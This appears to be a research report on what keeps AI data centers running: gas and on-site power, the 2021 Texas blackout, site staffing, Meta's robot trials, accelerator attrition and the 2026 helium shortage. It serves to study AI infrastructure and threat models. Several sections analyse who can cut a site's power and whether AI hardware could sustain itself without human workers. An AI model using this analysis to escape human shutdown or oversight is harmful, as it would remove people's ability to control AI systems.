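Gas plants can keep running longer during a supply disruption if their owners pay for backup. Some sites can store liquefied gas or switch to a second fuel, and a second pipeline helps if it draws on a different source. Owners can also contract for firm service, which guarantees gas up to a daily maximum, instead of interruptible service, which the pipeline company can cut off when supplies run short.

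Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They pollute less, which makes permits easier to get, but they still need a gas pipeline. In New Mexico, Oracle replaced the turbines and diesel generators planned for its Project Jupiter data center with 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. The pipeline for them was due in August 2026, but regulators had not approved a route by then.

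Only solar power needs no fuel deliveries. The data center developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small site in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, with the grid as backup. If the panels average a quarter of their maximum output over day and night, they supply 3 megawatts, and full batteries could supply that much power for 21 hours. A one-gigawatt site of the same design would need 4 gigawatts of panels and 21 gigawatt-hours of batteries.

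Nuclear plants can run longer without a fuel delivery than any other plant that needs them. If deliveries stopped at a random time, an average reactor would be halfway through its fuel, with 9 to 12 months left. New reactors at data centers are still only plans, however. Fermi has announced four large ones, which Thomas describes as years away from permits.

Maintenance sets a slower limit. Caterpillar, the largest supplier of these plants, gives 20,000 running hours as an example of when an engine needs a partial overhaul, and 80,000 for a major one. Engines from Jenbacher, another maker, can need major work after 60,000 or 80,000 hours. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 Jenbacher engines. If each ran 8,000 hours a year, one would need a major overhaul about every week on average. Without overhauls, the plant would keep running at first, but breakdowns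 would gradually use up the spare engines.

Developers who build on-site plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection can still face a wait for equipment. Five manufacturers account for 94% of the permitted or installed capacity that Thomas identified. The biggest turbine makers have few free delivery slots before 2030, and on-site plants compete with utilities and with data centers themselves for transformers and switchgear.

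### The Texas storm of February 2021

A grid power cut can interrupt gas supplies, because many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors run on grid electricity. Gas power stations then receive less fuel and generate less electricity, so the grid operator has to cut off more customers. An off-grid data center that runs on gas may therefore lose its fuel supply even if the power cut doesn't affect it directly.

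This loop occurred in Texas and its neighbours in February 2021, when severe cold hit both systems at once. Across the region, 1,045 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. For more than two days, Texas was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand.

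Operators across the region cut off about 23,400 megawatts of demand to keep the whole grid from collapsing. It was the largest controlled power cut in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half from its level earlier in the month, according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021). Gas-fired units made up 57% of the generating units that had trouble, and Utility Dive reports that their main problem was getting fuel.

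The cold started the crisis, and the loop made it worse. FERC and NERC report that wells froze and gas output fell in the week before 15 February, when the worst blackouts began. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports that the inquiry ranked frozen equipment at power plants as the top cause and frozen gas facilities as the second.

Power cuts then shut down some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations. *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), the preliminary findings of the FERC and NERC inquiry, reports that most of the gas facilities surveyed had no protection from such cuts. The cuts caused part of the fall in gas output, but the inquiry could not determine exactly how much.

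Gas producers also named loss of electricity as a main cause, along with frozen equipment, in Enverus' *Winter Storm Uri Natural Gas Analysis* (2021). The companies surveyed produced more than half of Texas's gas. They had an interest in blaming the power cuts, but the official findings support their basic claim.

More than a third of the planned on-site plants in Day and Chediak are in Texas. In a storm like the one in 2021, a data center with its own turbines, a single pipeline and no stored fuel could do worse than an ordinary one with a grid connection and two days of diesel. Its owner could reduce the risk with firm gas contracts and fuel on site, but both cost money, and on-site plants allow developers to leave out the diesel generators.

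### Who can still cut the power

On-site generation makes it harder to shut down a data center through the grid. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress, but disconnection has no effect on a site that draws no power from the grid.

The grid operator can still call on some behind-the-meter sites. By May 2026, Texas had approved two arrangements in which a data center draws on an existing power plant. In both, the data center must reduce its demand or switch to backup power when the operator asks, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

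At a fully off-grid site, whoever controls the gas supply can cut off the electricity, instead of the utility. Closing one valve could stop the site within minutes or hours if it has no stored fuel. A manufacturer that refused to supply parts would affect the site much more slowly, because the plant could probably run for months or years without them. Regulators have the most influence before a plant opens. For example, in August 2026, New Mexico's Supreme Court halted the proceedings over Project Jupiter's air permit.

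The most secure arrangement is a full-sized plant on site and a grid connection large enough for the whole data center, because anyone trying to cut off its power would have to block the gas and the grid at the same time. A smaller connection gives less protection. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000-megawatt site that can import only 250 megawatts, so if it lost its own plant, it would have to find other power for three quarters of its load or switch that load off. As more sites get grid connections and keep their own plants as backups, some data centers built to avoid the grid will have two sources of power, while most data centers have one.

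## The people who run data centers and power plants, and the robots that may replace them

A data center with two sources of power still needs people to look after both, but few of them work on site. A typical large data center building in Virginia has about 50 full-time workers, with perhaps a dozen there at any one time. Contractors come when something breaks, and thousands of other people supply the electricity, fuel and spare parts. Robots have started to do some of the work inside the building, but they are still slower than technicians and need supervision.

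### How many people work on site

The figure of 50 comes from JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission. Industry representatives told the commission that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker covers about 40, so 50 workers can keep an average of 12 people on site, or slightly fewer after holidays and sick leave. More of them work during the day. John Booth, a data center consultant, told Data Center Dynamics that a night shift usually has three people.

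AI campuses are much bigger, and forecasts of how many people they will employ vary widely. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Lancium has to create only 57 permanent jobs, according to Quartz. It agreed to this minimum in exchange for a limit on its taxable property value, so it had good reason to keep the number low. The city's development corporation expects about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase, and Crusoe, another of the site's developers, plans to hire more than 100 people. Meta expects about 500 permanent workers at its Louisiana site, and Microsoft expects up to 600 at La Porte, Indiana.

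Oracle gives the highest figure. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026) writes that the company's AI data centers typically employ more than a thousand people each as they begin operating and grow. Pitcock is an Oracle executive writing for towns that may host a data center, and the figure may include people still fitting out later phases. But the Abilene campus was planned at about 4 million square feet, 16 times the size of the typical Virginia building. At Virginia's ratio of workers to floor space, it would need 800 workers, much closer to Oracle's figure than to 57. Even a thousand workers would be fewer than one per megawatt of the campus's planned 1.2 gigawatts.

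### An ordinary week and a bad night

In an ordinary week, technicians replace failed parts and cables, restart servers that have frozen, and install new ones. Facility engineers watch the power and cooling systems, test the backup generators, and service pumps and chillers before they fail. Guards patrol the site, and logistics staff order parts and receive deliveries. Much of this work can wait a few hours or days, because other servers can take over from a broken one.

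In an emergency, a few people may have to reach a lot of equipment quickly. On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney. The grid voltage dipped, and the chillers cooling several buildings shut down. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, so the night team went from roof to roof to restart them by hand.

By the time the team reached the last five chillers, the water in the pipes was too hot for them to start safely. Nearly three hours after the voltage dip, staff began shutting down computers remotely to protect them and the data they held. That let the water cool, and the chillers were running again about 40 minutes later. Most services recovered the same day, but the last ones took until 3 September.

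Microsoft first said its night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and temporarily increased the team to seven. It later said three would have been enough if they had started with the chillers serving the busiest halls. Other people were on site, but only these three were available to reset chillers.

Booth says that data centers often rely on outside contractors who promise to arrive within four hours. In Sydney, a contractor called at the moment of the voltage dip could have arrived after the computers had begun shutting down. The chips in liquid-cooled AI systems can overheat within seconds, before anyone could reach a pump, so automatic controls have to protect them. People then get the site running again.

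### The people who come from outside

A site's own staff can't do every repair. Makers of chillers, generators and switchgear send specialists, and overhauling a large gas engine takes a crew of mechanics. OpenAI's Shackelford County campus would need such a crew about once a week.

Building or rebuilding a site takes far more people than running one. An ordinary Virginia project has about 1,500 workers on site at its peak, according to JLARC, and Abilene had about 4,000. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new capacity takes about 5 person-years of skilled work for the data center, 6 for the power plant and 0.05 for transmission lines. A one-gigawatt site with its own new power plant would therefore take about 11,000 person-years, or 5,500 people working for two years.

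A finished site doesn't need those builders every day, but it needs them again after a fire or an attack, or when its owner installs a new generation of chips. JLARC estimates that the industry supports 74,000 jobs in Virginia, mostly through construction. That figure measures economic benefit, not how many people the machines need to keep running. It also leaves out most of the people elsewhere who make the chips, and their number matters to whether AI could ever sustain itself.

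### Crews at power plants and on power lines

The number of people who work at a power plant depends more on its type than on how much electricity it makes. The figures below are rough, and individual plants differ.

| Type of plant | Typical permanent staff | What operators can do from elsewhere | What still takes people on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 20 to 40 at a large plant | Start, stop and adjust many smaller units | Inspections, filter and oil changes, overhauls |
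| Nuclear | 500 to 800 | Very little beyond monitoring | Running the reactor, security, refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | None at many small dams, hundreds at the largest | Start turbines and open gates | Clearing debris, repairing gates and generators |
| Solar | None to a few technicians | Nearly all daily operation | Replacing inverters and damaged panels, cutting plants back |

One control room can already run dozens of solar farms or small dams remotely, and a technician may visit each site only every few days or weeks. Nuclear plants need far more people on site. American rules require at least four licensed operators on every shift at a plant with one running reactor, and hundreds of extra contractors arrive for each refuelling.

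A company that builds a power plant for its data center also has to staff the plant. Crusoe's planned hires in Abilene include turbine operators, who would work for the power company if the data center bought its electricity from the public grid.

The grid runs with few people until something breaks. Most substations have no permanent staff, and operators in distant control rooms can open and close the switches. They can often route power around a damaged line, but crews have to go out and repair it. After Hurricane Helene in September 2024, power companies gathered around 50,000 workers from across the United States and Canada to repair the damage, about a thousand times the staff of a typical Virginia data center.

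### Meta's robot trials

Data center operators have good reason to want robots. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53% have trouble finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. The biggest shortages are of electrical staff and of junior and mid-level operations staff.

Meta is running the best-documented trials of robot technicians. Most of the details come from current and former Meta workers who spoke to WIRED magazine. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarizes WIRED's reporting, as do several other outlets.

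| Machine | Task | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics | Swapping network cables in Altoona, Iowa | On trial since June 2025 |
| Wheeled ABB robots with a six-jointed arm | Reseating components (pulling them out and pushing them back in) in New Albany, Ohio | On trial |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switching servers off and on | On trial |
| Mechanical finger | Pressing the power button on a Mac Mini or similar computer | In use |
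| Self-driving tugs | Moving heavy racks | In use at several sites |
| Inventory robots | Tracking equipment and inspecting failures | In use at several sites |

The robots in trials work under human supervision and are slower than technicians. People have to open doors for some of them and guide them between buildings, and cables on the floor can stop them. Workers complain about the time robots spend charging. The inventory robots have trouble with corners, and their black-and-white cameras can't distinguish a green status light from a red one.

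Some of these problems look easy to fix, with a cheap color camera or automatic doors. Dense cabling is harder, because cables bend, hide one another and snag, and pulling the wrong one can disconnect a working machine. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Those are AI machines, so the robots are weakest with the equipment that matters most to this report.

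One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Techstrong IT points out that Meta has made no such projection. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned the estimate into a warning that robots could replace 80% of the human roles, which is a much larger claim. If robots did 80% of a technician's tasks, one person might cover the work of five, but the site would still need that person.

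Meta says it needs "more workers, not fewer", and it is training thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. But Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* describes low morale in Altoona, where workers expect robots to take their jobs within a few years. Both Meta and the workers could be right for a while, since a company building this fast can hire more people in total even as each data center needs fewer.

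### What other robots can do

Microsoft has gone further with cables, at least in demonstrations. *CRAFT*, a page about the company's robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for GB200 systems, the generation before GB300. The robot finds the port by measuring the force on its gripper. For crowded racks, the team built a tool modelled on chopsticks that slides between cables and separates them so a second arm can reach the port. The page doesn't give the robot's failure rate or speed, both of which matter in a working data center.

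The robots in regular use mostly do inspections and carry things. Data centers are buying robot dogs, at $175,000 to $300,000 each, to patrol, map sites and spot leaks, according to *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026). The maker, Boston Dynamics, says they pay for themselves within two years. Someone else still has to repair the leaks they find. In October 2025, Taiwanese manufacturers showed robots that can do some hands-on maintenance by refilling liquid cooling systems, according to TechRadar's *Robots that can automatically refill liquid cooling systems unveiled at OCP Summit*.

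Weight is another obstacle. In Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, a Meta executive compares the weight of an AI rack to an African elephant's, and one tray of equipment can weigh 60 to 70 pounds. A robot that swaps out such a tray has to be strong as well as precise.

Construction robots are further along because drilling thousands of identical holes suits a machine. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (January 2026) reports that a robot from DEWALT and August Robotics drilled more than 90,000 holes in a pilot, up to ten times faster than the usual methods. The article predicts that patrol robots will spread within one to two years and that simple repair work will become partly autonomous within two to four. It also predicts that robots will swap components more easily in racks designed for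 them, but these racks would take longer to spread because operators keep old buildings in use.

Automation also requires operators to let machines act. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents would trust a well-trained AI system to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, and 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed limits. Only 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

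### Hands without expertise

Even without robots, AI could reduce the need for skilled staff. A worker with little training could wear a camera and follow spoken instructions from an AI system with access to the building's plans, its sensor readings and the manual for every machine.

The Sydney outage suggests where an AI system would help. If Microsoft is right that three people could have saved the two halls by restarting the chillers in a better order, the team was large enough but needed better instructions. With live temperature readings, an AI system could have worked out that order in seconds, though three people would still have had to climb to the roof to restart the chillers. In the 2026 survey, 89% of operators who had suffered an impactful outage said better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

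How much training the instructions could replace depends on the job. Oracle supports a 12-week course for data center technicians, so the instructions couldn't save much training there. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four to five years. CSIS notes that tradespeople often learn to recognize hazards by working beside experienced colleagues. A beginner who misunderstands an instruction about high-voltage switchgear could die. There is little public evidence on how well beginners do such work with AI guidance.

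If it worked, the site would still need people, but it would depend less on any particular person. In Emerson's terms, a group of 50 specialists has power over a data center because the owner can't easily find another 50. If anyone who can climb a ladder and turn a wrench could do the job, the owner could replace strikers within days.

### If robots did 95% of the work

If machines did 95% of the tasks at a large data center and the people who did the rest stopped coming, the computers themselves could probably run for years. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the coast of Scotland, and over two years without repairs they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land. Dry nitrogen filled the container, cold seawater surrounded it, and a cable from the shore supplied its electricity. Those were ordinary servers, and dense AI racks may do worse.

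*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a way to estimate the decline. It models a one-megawatt data center in orbit that robots maintain without a crew. The station needs about 400 service operations a year, of which about 70 deal with failures or worn-out parts and the rest are planned replacements. If the robots missed 5% of those 70, 3.5 faults a year would go unrepaired. If each fault disabled one of the station's 5-kilowatt computing units, the station would lose 17.5 kilowatts a year, or less than 2% of its capacity. After five years it would still have about 91%.

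These are calculations for hardware that nobody has built, and conditions in orbit differ from those on the ground. They also assume that each fault stays small. A failed chiller, pump or main switch can stop a whole hall, and for faults like these the useful number is the average time until one defeats the machines:

average time in years = 1 ÷ (serious faults per year × share that machines can't fix)

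If there is one serious fault a month and machines can fix 95% of them, the average time until a fault they can't fix is 1 ÷ (12 × 0.05) years, or about 20 months. The monthly rate is an assumption, and 95% is probably too high. Most tasks in a data center are small and repetitive, such as swapping cables and restarting servers, so machines could do 95% of all tasks and still fail to fix most serious faults. If they could fix only half of the serious faults, the average time would fall to two months.

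Turyshev's target for the orbital station is much stricter than 95%. At most one operation in 1,000 should need outside help, and ideally one in 10,000. If machines at a site on the ground left one task in 20 undone, that would be 50 times the one-in-1,000 limit. A one-gigawatt site with as many operations per megawatt as the station would be left with another 55 or so unfinished tasks each day.

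A long blackout would stop the site sooner. Most operators that JLARC interviewed had experienced no more than two minor outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting only a few hours. Automatic switches and generators could handle many of these without anyone present. In a longer outage, full tanks would usually run the site for 12 hours to four days, after which a tanker driver would have to deliver more fuel.

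Owners can lengthen all these times by installing more spares and running fewer computers. They can also eliminate manual jobs without buying a robot. After the Sydney outage, Microsoft updated the software that controls its chillers so that they should restart automatically after a voltage dip.

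## Replacing worn-out chips and equipment

Even a site with enough people or robots to do every repair needs spare parts. Accelerators, pumps and transformers all break eventually, and the replacements may come from factories on another continent. If those factories stopped, the AI population would stop growing almost at once but could go on computing for years. The number of years would depend mainly on how quickly equipment failed permanently. Meta's published logs suggest that between 3% and 9% of accelerators do so each year, and the true figure may be lower.

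### What breaks in a large cluster

The best-known record of failures during AI training is in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of training Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Apart from planned maintenance, there were 419 interruptions, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

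*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar log for another Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause of interruption | Llama 3 job (16,384 GPUs) | Newer job (about 32,000 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, apart from its memory | 148 | 50 |
| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 72 | 155 |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 |
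| Software bugs | 54 | 48 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Wrong results without an error message | 6 | 37 |
| Solid-state drives | 3 | 30 |
| Power supplies | 3 | Not listed |
| Cooling | Not listed | 2 |
| All causes, including others | 419 | 678 |

The newer job was more reliable for its size. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for the Llama 3 job, which had eight GPUs in each server. Meta had fixed some specific faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively.

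Memory is now the biggest problem in Meta's logs. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, cite a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they carry more memory. By contrast, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU in a University of Illinois cluster. They mostly studied A100s and other GPUs of that generation, which may explain the difference.

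The hardest faults to find are those that give wrong results without stopping the machine. Meta traced its 37 cases to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

Network parts rarely fail, but a large cluster has so many that failures are frequent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that about 0.057% of links and 0.051% of rack switches at Alibaba fail each month, or less than 1% a year. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour. Dividing five years (43,800 hours) by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

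Power supply and cooling failures rarely appear in these logs, partly because a spare usually takes over before the job stops. Pumps wear out at their bearings and seals. Heat breaks down a transformer's insulation, usually over decades. Operators publish little about how often pumps or transformers fail.

### From interruptions to attrition

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of about one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, which would be 17.5% a year. But dividing the Llama 3 training job's total GPU hours by all 419 of its interruptions gives almost exactly the same number, and those interruptions include software bugs and loose cables, which are not chip failures.

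Counting only the 148 faulty GPUs and the 72 memory faults gives a better estimate of 220 faults among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, or about 9% a year. This is probably still too high, because it assumes that every fault ruined a chip. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and Kim and colleagues cite a smaller study in which it fixed 73%.

The same method gives about 3% a year for Meta's newer job, again with eight GPUs to a server. Counting every PCIe fault as a dead GPU raises the estimate to 5%, though some of those faults were in drives.

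Old chips can also work well. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a year of running a cluster built from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model released in 2018. The cluster had eight true hardware failures, and only one was a GPU. This suggests that the usual lifetime of five to seven years is not a physical limit, although the researchers had tested the chips first and thrown out the weak ones, and one failure is too few to give a reliable rate. Data centers typically retire GPUs after about three years, when better ones are available, and many of the old ones still work.

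At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. These rates include failures that can be repaired, but more of these failures would become permanent losses if the vendor were gone.

If the same share of the surviving chips fails every year, the number left follows an exponential curve:

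N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−λt</sup>

N<sub>0</sub> is the number of chips at the start, t is the time in years and λ is the yearly attrition rate. At a rate of 9%, 64% of the chips are left after five years (e<sup>−0.45</sup>), and half are left after about 7.7 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.09).

| Yearly attrition | Basis | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
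| 3% | Meta's newer job | 97% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | Llama 3 job | 91% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 years |
| 24% | IBM's 2% a month, with no repairs | 79% | 30% | 9% | 2.9 years |

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats an eight-year-old chip as no more likely to fail than a new one. Real hardware wears out. Solder joints crack after many cycles of heating and cooling, for example, so the failure rate eventually rises. Engineers often describe this with a Weibull curve:

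N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−(t/τ)<sup>k</sup></sup>

Here τ sets the time scale and k sets how fast the failure rate rises with age. When k is 1, the rate is constant. If 64% of chips are left after five years, then 41% would be left after ten years at a constant rate, but less than 3% if k is 3. These two cases would be hard to tell apart with five years of data, and most AI chips now running are younger than that. The value of k is therefore the biggest uncertainty in any estimate of how long the AI population could last without new chips.

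When chips share parts, one failure can idle many working chips. Groups of linked GPUs often split each step of a calculation, so a single dead GPU makes the whole group less useful, as *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out. At 9% annual attrition, a 72-GPU rack has about a 42% chance of losing at least one GPU in any month. The paper assumes that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, but says this may be too optimistic for parts in high demand.

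When a large training job runs across many GPUs, one failure can stop the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting everything takes 10 minutes, so the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. They divide the job among groups of GPUs that can fail separately, which raises the share to 80%. Answering users' questions is easier to divide up, because a failed server interrupts only the work it was doing.

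Networks and storage are shared too. The Illinois cluster had eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years, none of them caused by GPU errors. Networks caused three, file systems two, maintenance two and a tornado one.

Technicians could also slow the decline by stripping dead machines for parts. If 10 servers out of 100 have a dead circuit board and another 10 have a dead power supply, swapping parts brings the number of working servers from 80 back up to 90. This wouldn't help with the most common fault in Meta's newer log, which is in high-bandwidth memory, because the manufacturer seals that memory into the same package as the processor.

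Operators could also run chips at lower power, which keeps them cooler and slows many kinds of wear. They could switch some machines off and keep them as spares. Nobody has published good evidence on how many years these measures would add for modern accelerators.

### One accelerator, traced back to the quartz

Replacing a failed accelerator depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online atlas of this chain, counts more than 100 companies in 15 countries. It marks 32 points where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

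Van de Graaf (2025) writes in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the specialized chips for training advanced AI. The table starts with a finished server and works backward.

| Step | What happens there | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Boards | Machines attach the packaged chip to a circuit board with power regulators and connectors | Many firms |
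| Packaging | Machines join the processor and its memory on one base | Mostly TSMC, with backlogs measured in years |
| Memory | Factories make memory chips and stack them | Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make about two-thirds of all memory chips |
| Chip factory (fab) | Machines build the circuits on a silicon wafer, layer by layer | TSMC |
| Lithography | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest patterns | ASML of the Netherlands, with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss |
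| Other fab machines | Machines add, etch and inspect layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the US, and Tokyo Electron of Japan |
| Gases and chemicals | Helium carries heat away; photoresist reacts to the light | Helium mainly from the US, Qatar and Russia; photoresist mainly from Japan |
| Silicon | Refiners purify it, and wafer makers grow crystals and slice them | China does 80–90% of silicon refining, much of it for other products |
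| Quartz | Mines supply high-purity quartz for growing the crystals | Spruce Pine, North Carolina |

The term "sole supplier" is sometimes too strong. Globaia lists photoresist from the Japanese company Shin-Etsu as having no alternative, but other Japanese firms make photoresist too. ASML, however, is the only company that sells EUV machines, which produce their light by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

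Losing some of these suppliers would disrupt chip production sooner than losing others. If TSMC's factories closed, production of new AI chips would nearly stop. If ASML closed, fabs could keep using the machines they have, at least until the machines needed parts or service that only ASML can provide. A fab that lost its supply of a gas or chemical could run until its stocks were gone.

Governments can exploit these bottlenecks. Van de Graaf notes that in 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and has since added others, including tungsten. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips. Even without restrictions, a newcomer would struggle to copy most of these steps because so much of the know-how is unwritten.

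### The helium shortage of 2026

The war in the Gulf that damaged Amazon's data centers also tested the supply of helium, one of these inputs, which fabs use to carry heat away from wafers. Another unreactive gas such as neon could do this, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said it might cost 10,000 times as much.

On 2 March 2026, Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex shut down after drone strikes, removing about 30% of the world's helium supply, TrendForce reported. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz. Tom's Hardware reported that about 200 special helium containers were stuck near the strait.

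The biggest chipmaking countries depended heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea got 64.7% of its helium imports there in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

Nobody outside the companies knew how long their stocks would last. The trade press ran a headline saying the chip industry had two weeks. A helium consultant said chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. A supplier to Samsung told Reuters, in a report carried by Deccan Herald, that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth. A Korean industry official quoted in The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* (2026) said the industry could hold out for "a few months" before the risks rose sharply.

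These estimates leave out the deliveries that continue. A better formula is:

endurance in months = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly deliveries)

A company that lost 65% of its helium deliveries and found no other seller would use up a six-month stock in about nine months, and a six-week stock in about nine weeks. Recycling makes the stock last longer. TSMC recovers 80–90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, so it needs only 10–20% as much new helium as a fab that recycles none.

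The big chipmakers kept their plants running through the helium supply shock. In *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, Petroni and Orru reported in June that Infineon and STMicroelectronics had seen no effect on production and that TSMC expected no significant one. Spot prices had more than doubled early in the war, but chipmakers could afford to outbid almost all other buyers. They use about a quarter of the world's helium, so the 70% that was still available was nearly three times what they needed. Underground caverns also held more than a year's supply for the chip industry.

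Suppliers also changed quickly. By July, the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Other governments restricted exports to protect their own users. Russia did so in April, and China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July, according to Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (2026).

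The shortage lasted longer than many helium stocks would have. Qatar was preparing to resume gas shipments in June, but *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reported in late October that the country's helium exports were still severely curtailed. The United States had sold its national helium reserve in 2024, so it could no longer draw on it. In November, eight months after the strikes, a chemist told Marketplace that she had heard of no plant closures. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American chipmaker, said one of its three suppliers was limiting deliveries.

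The war also disrupted aluminum supplies and threatened other inputs. Chipmakers use bromine in forming circuits, and EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that South Korea gets 90% of its bromine from Israel. It also reports that the South Korean government began reviewing 14 chip materials and types of equipment that came largely from the Middle East.

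AI chips would probably be among the last to suffer from this kind of shortage. According to S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing*, the main danger is a gradual shift of scarce factory capacity toward the most profitable chips, rather than a shutdown. Shortages would affect cars, phones and hospital scanners first.

Helium was a fairly easy test, however, because most of the supply survived and buyers could redirect it by paying more. If ASML stopped making EUV machines, chipmakers could not get new ones by outbidding rivals.

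### Waiting for transformers and turbines

Heavy electrical equipment depends less on single suppliers than chips do, but buyers face long waits. According to Globaia, backlogs for large transformers are years long. Turbine makers have few slots free before 2030, so a large turbine ordered now would often take more than three years to arrive.

Such waits slow new construction far more than they affect sites already running, because a working transformer may last for decades and needs replacing only if it fails. But if a main transformer fails and there is no spare, the chips it powers may sit idle for as long as a new customer would wait for a transformer. An owner can avoid this by keeping a spare on site, sharing one with other companies or buying a used one. Companies can't protect themselves as simply against delays in large chip orders, because chips stockpiled for five years would be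 outdated.

### Keeping a population going and making it grow

Replacing dead accelerators takes much less production than adding new ones. The relationship is simple:

yearly change = new accelerators − λ × accelerators running

Suppose ten million accelerators are running and 9% fail each year. Owners would need 900,000 new ones a year to keep the same number running. Cao and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped more than three million GPUs to data centers in 2023. At that rate of production, the number running would grow by 2.1 million in the first year, or 21%. If production fell by 70%, there would be just enough new accelerators to replace the failed ones, and the number running would hold steady.

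A chip industry less than a third as large could therefore keep this population going, but it would still need every step in the table. For example, it would need fewer EUV machines but would still depend on the company that makes them.

If production stopped completely, growth would end once owners had installed the last finished chips. Existing machines would keep running as long as other industries supplied power, pumps and coolant. At a constant failure rate of 9% a year, the number of working chips would take about 26 years to fall to a tenth. With the Weibull curve above, it would take less than nine years. A tenth of the AI chips sold by 2025 would still draw about 3 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as the computing hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

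Owners would also stop throwing old chips away. They could reuse millions of retired GPUs, but these would use more electricity than newer chips for the same work. Cao and colleagues found that, on the average grid, second-hand V100s caused over 40 times the carbon emissions of the latest hardware for each word-sized piece of text from a large model, mostly because they used more power.

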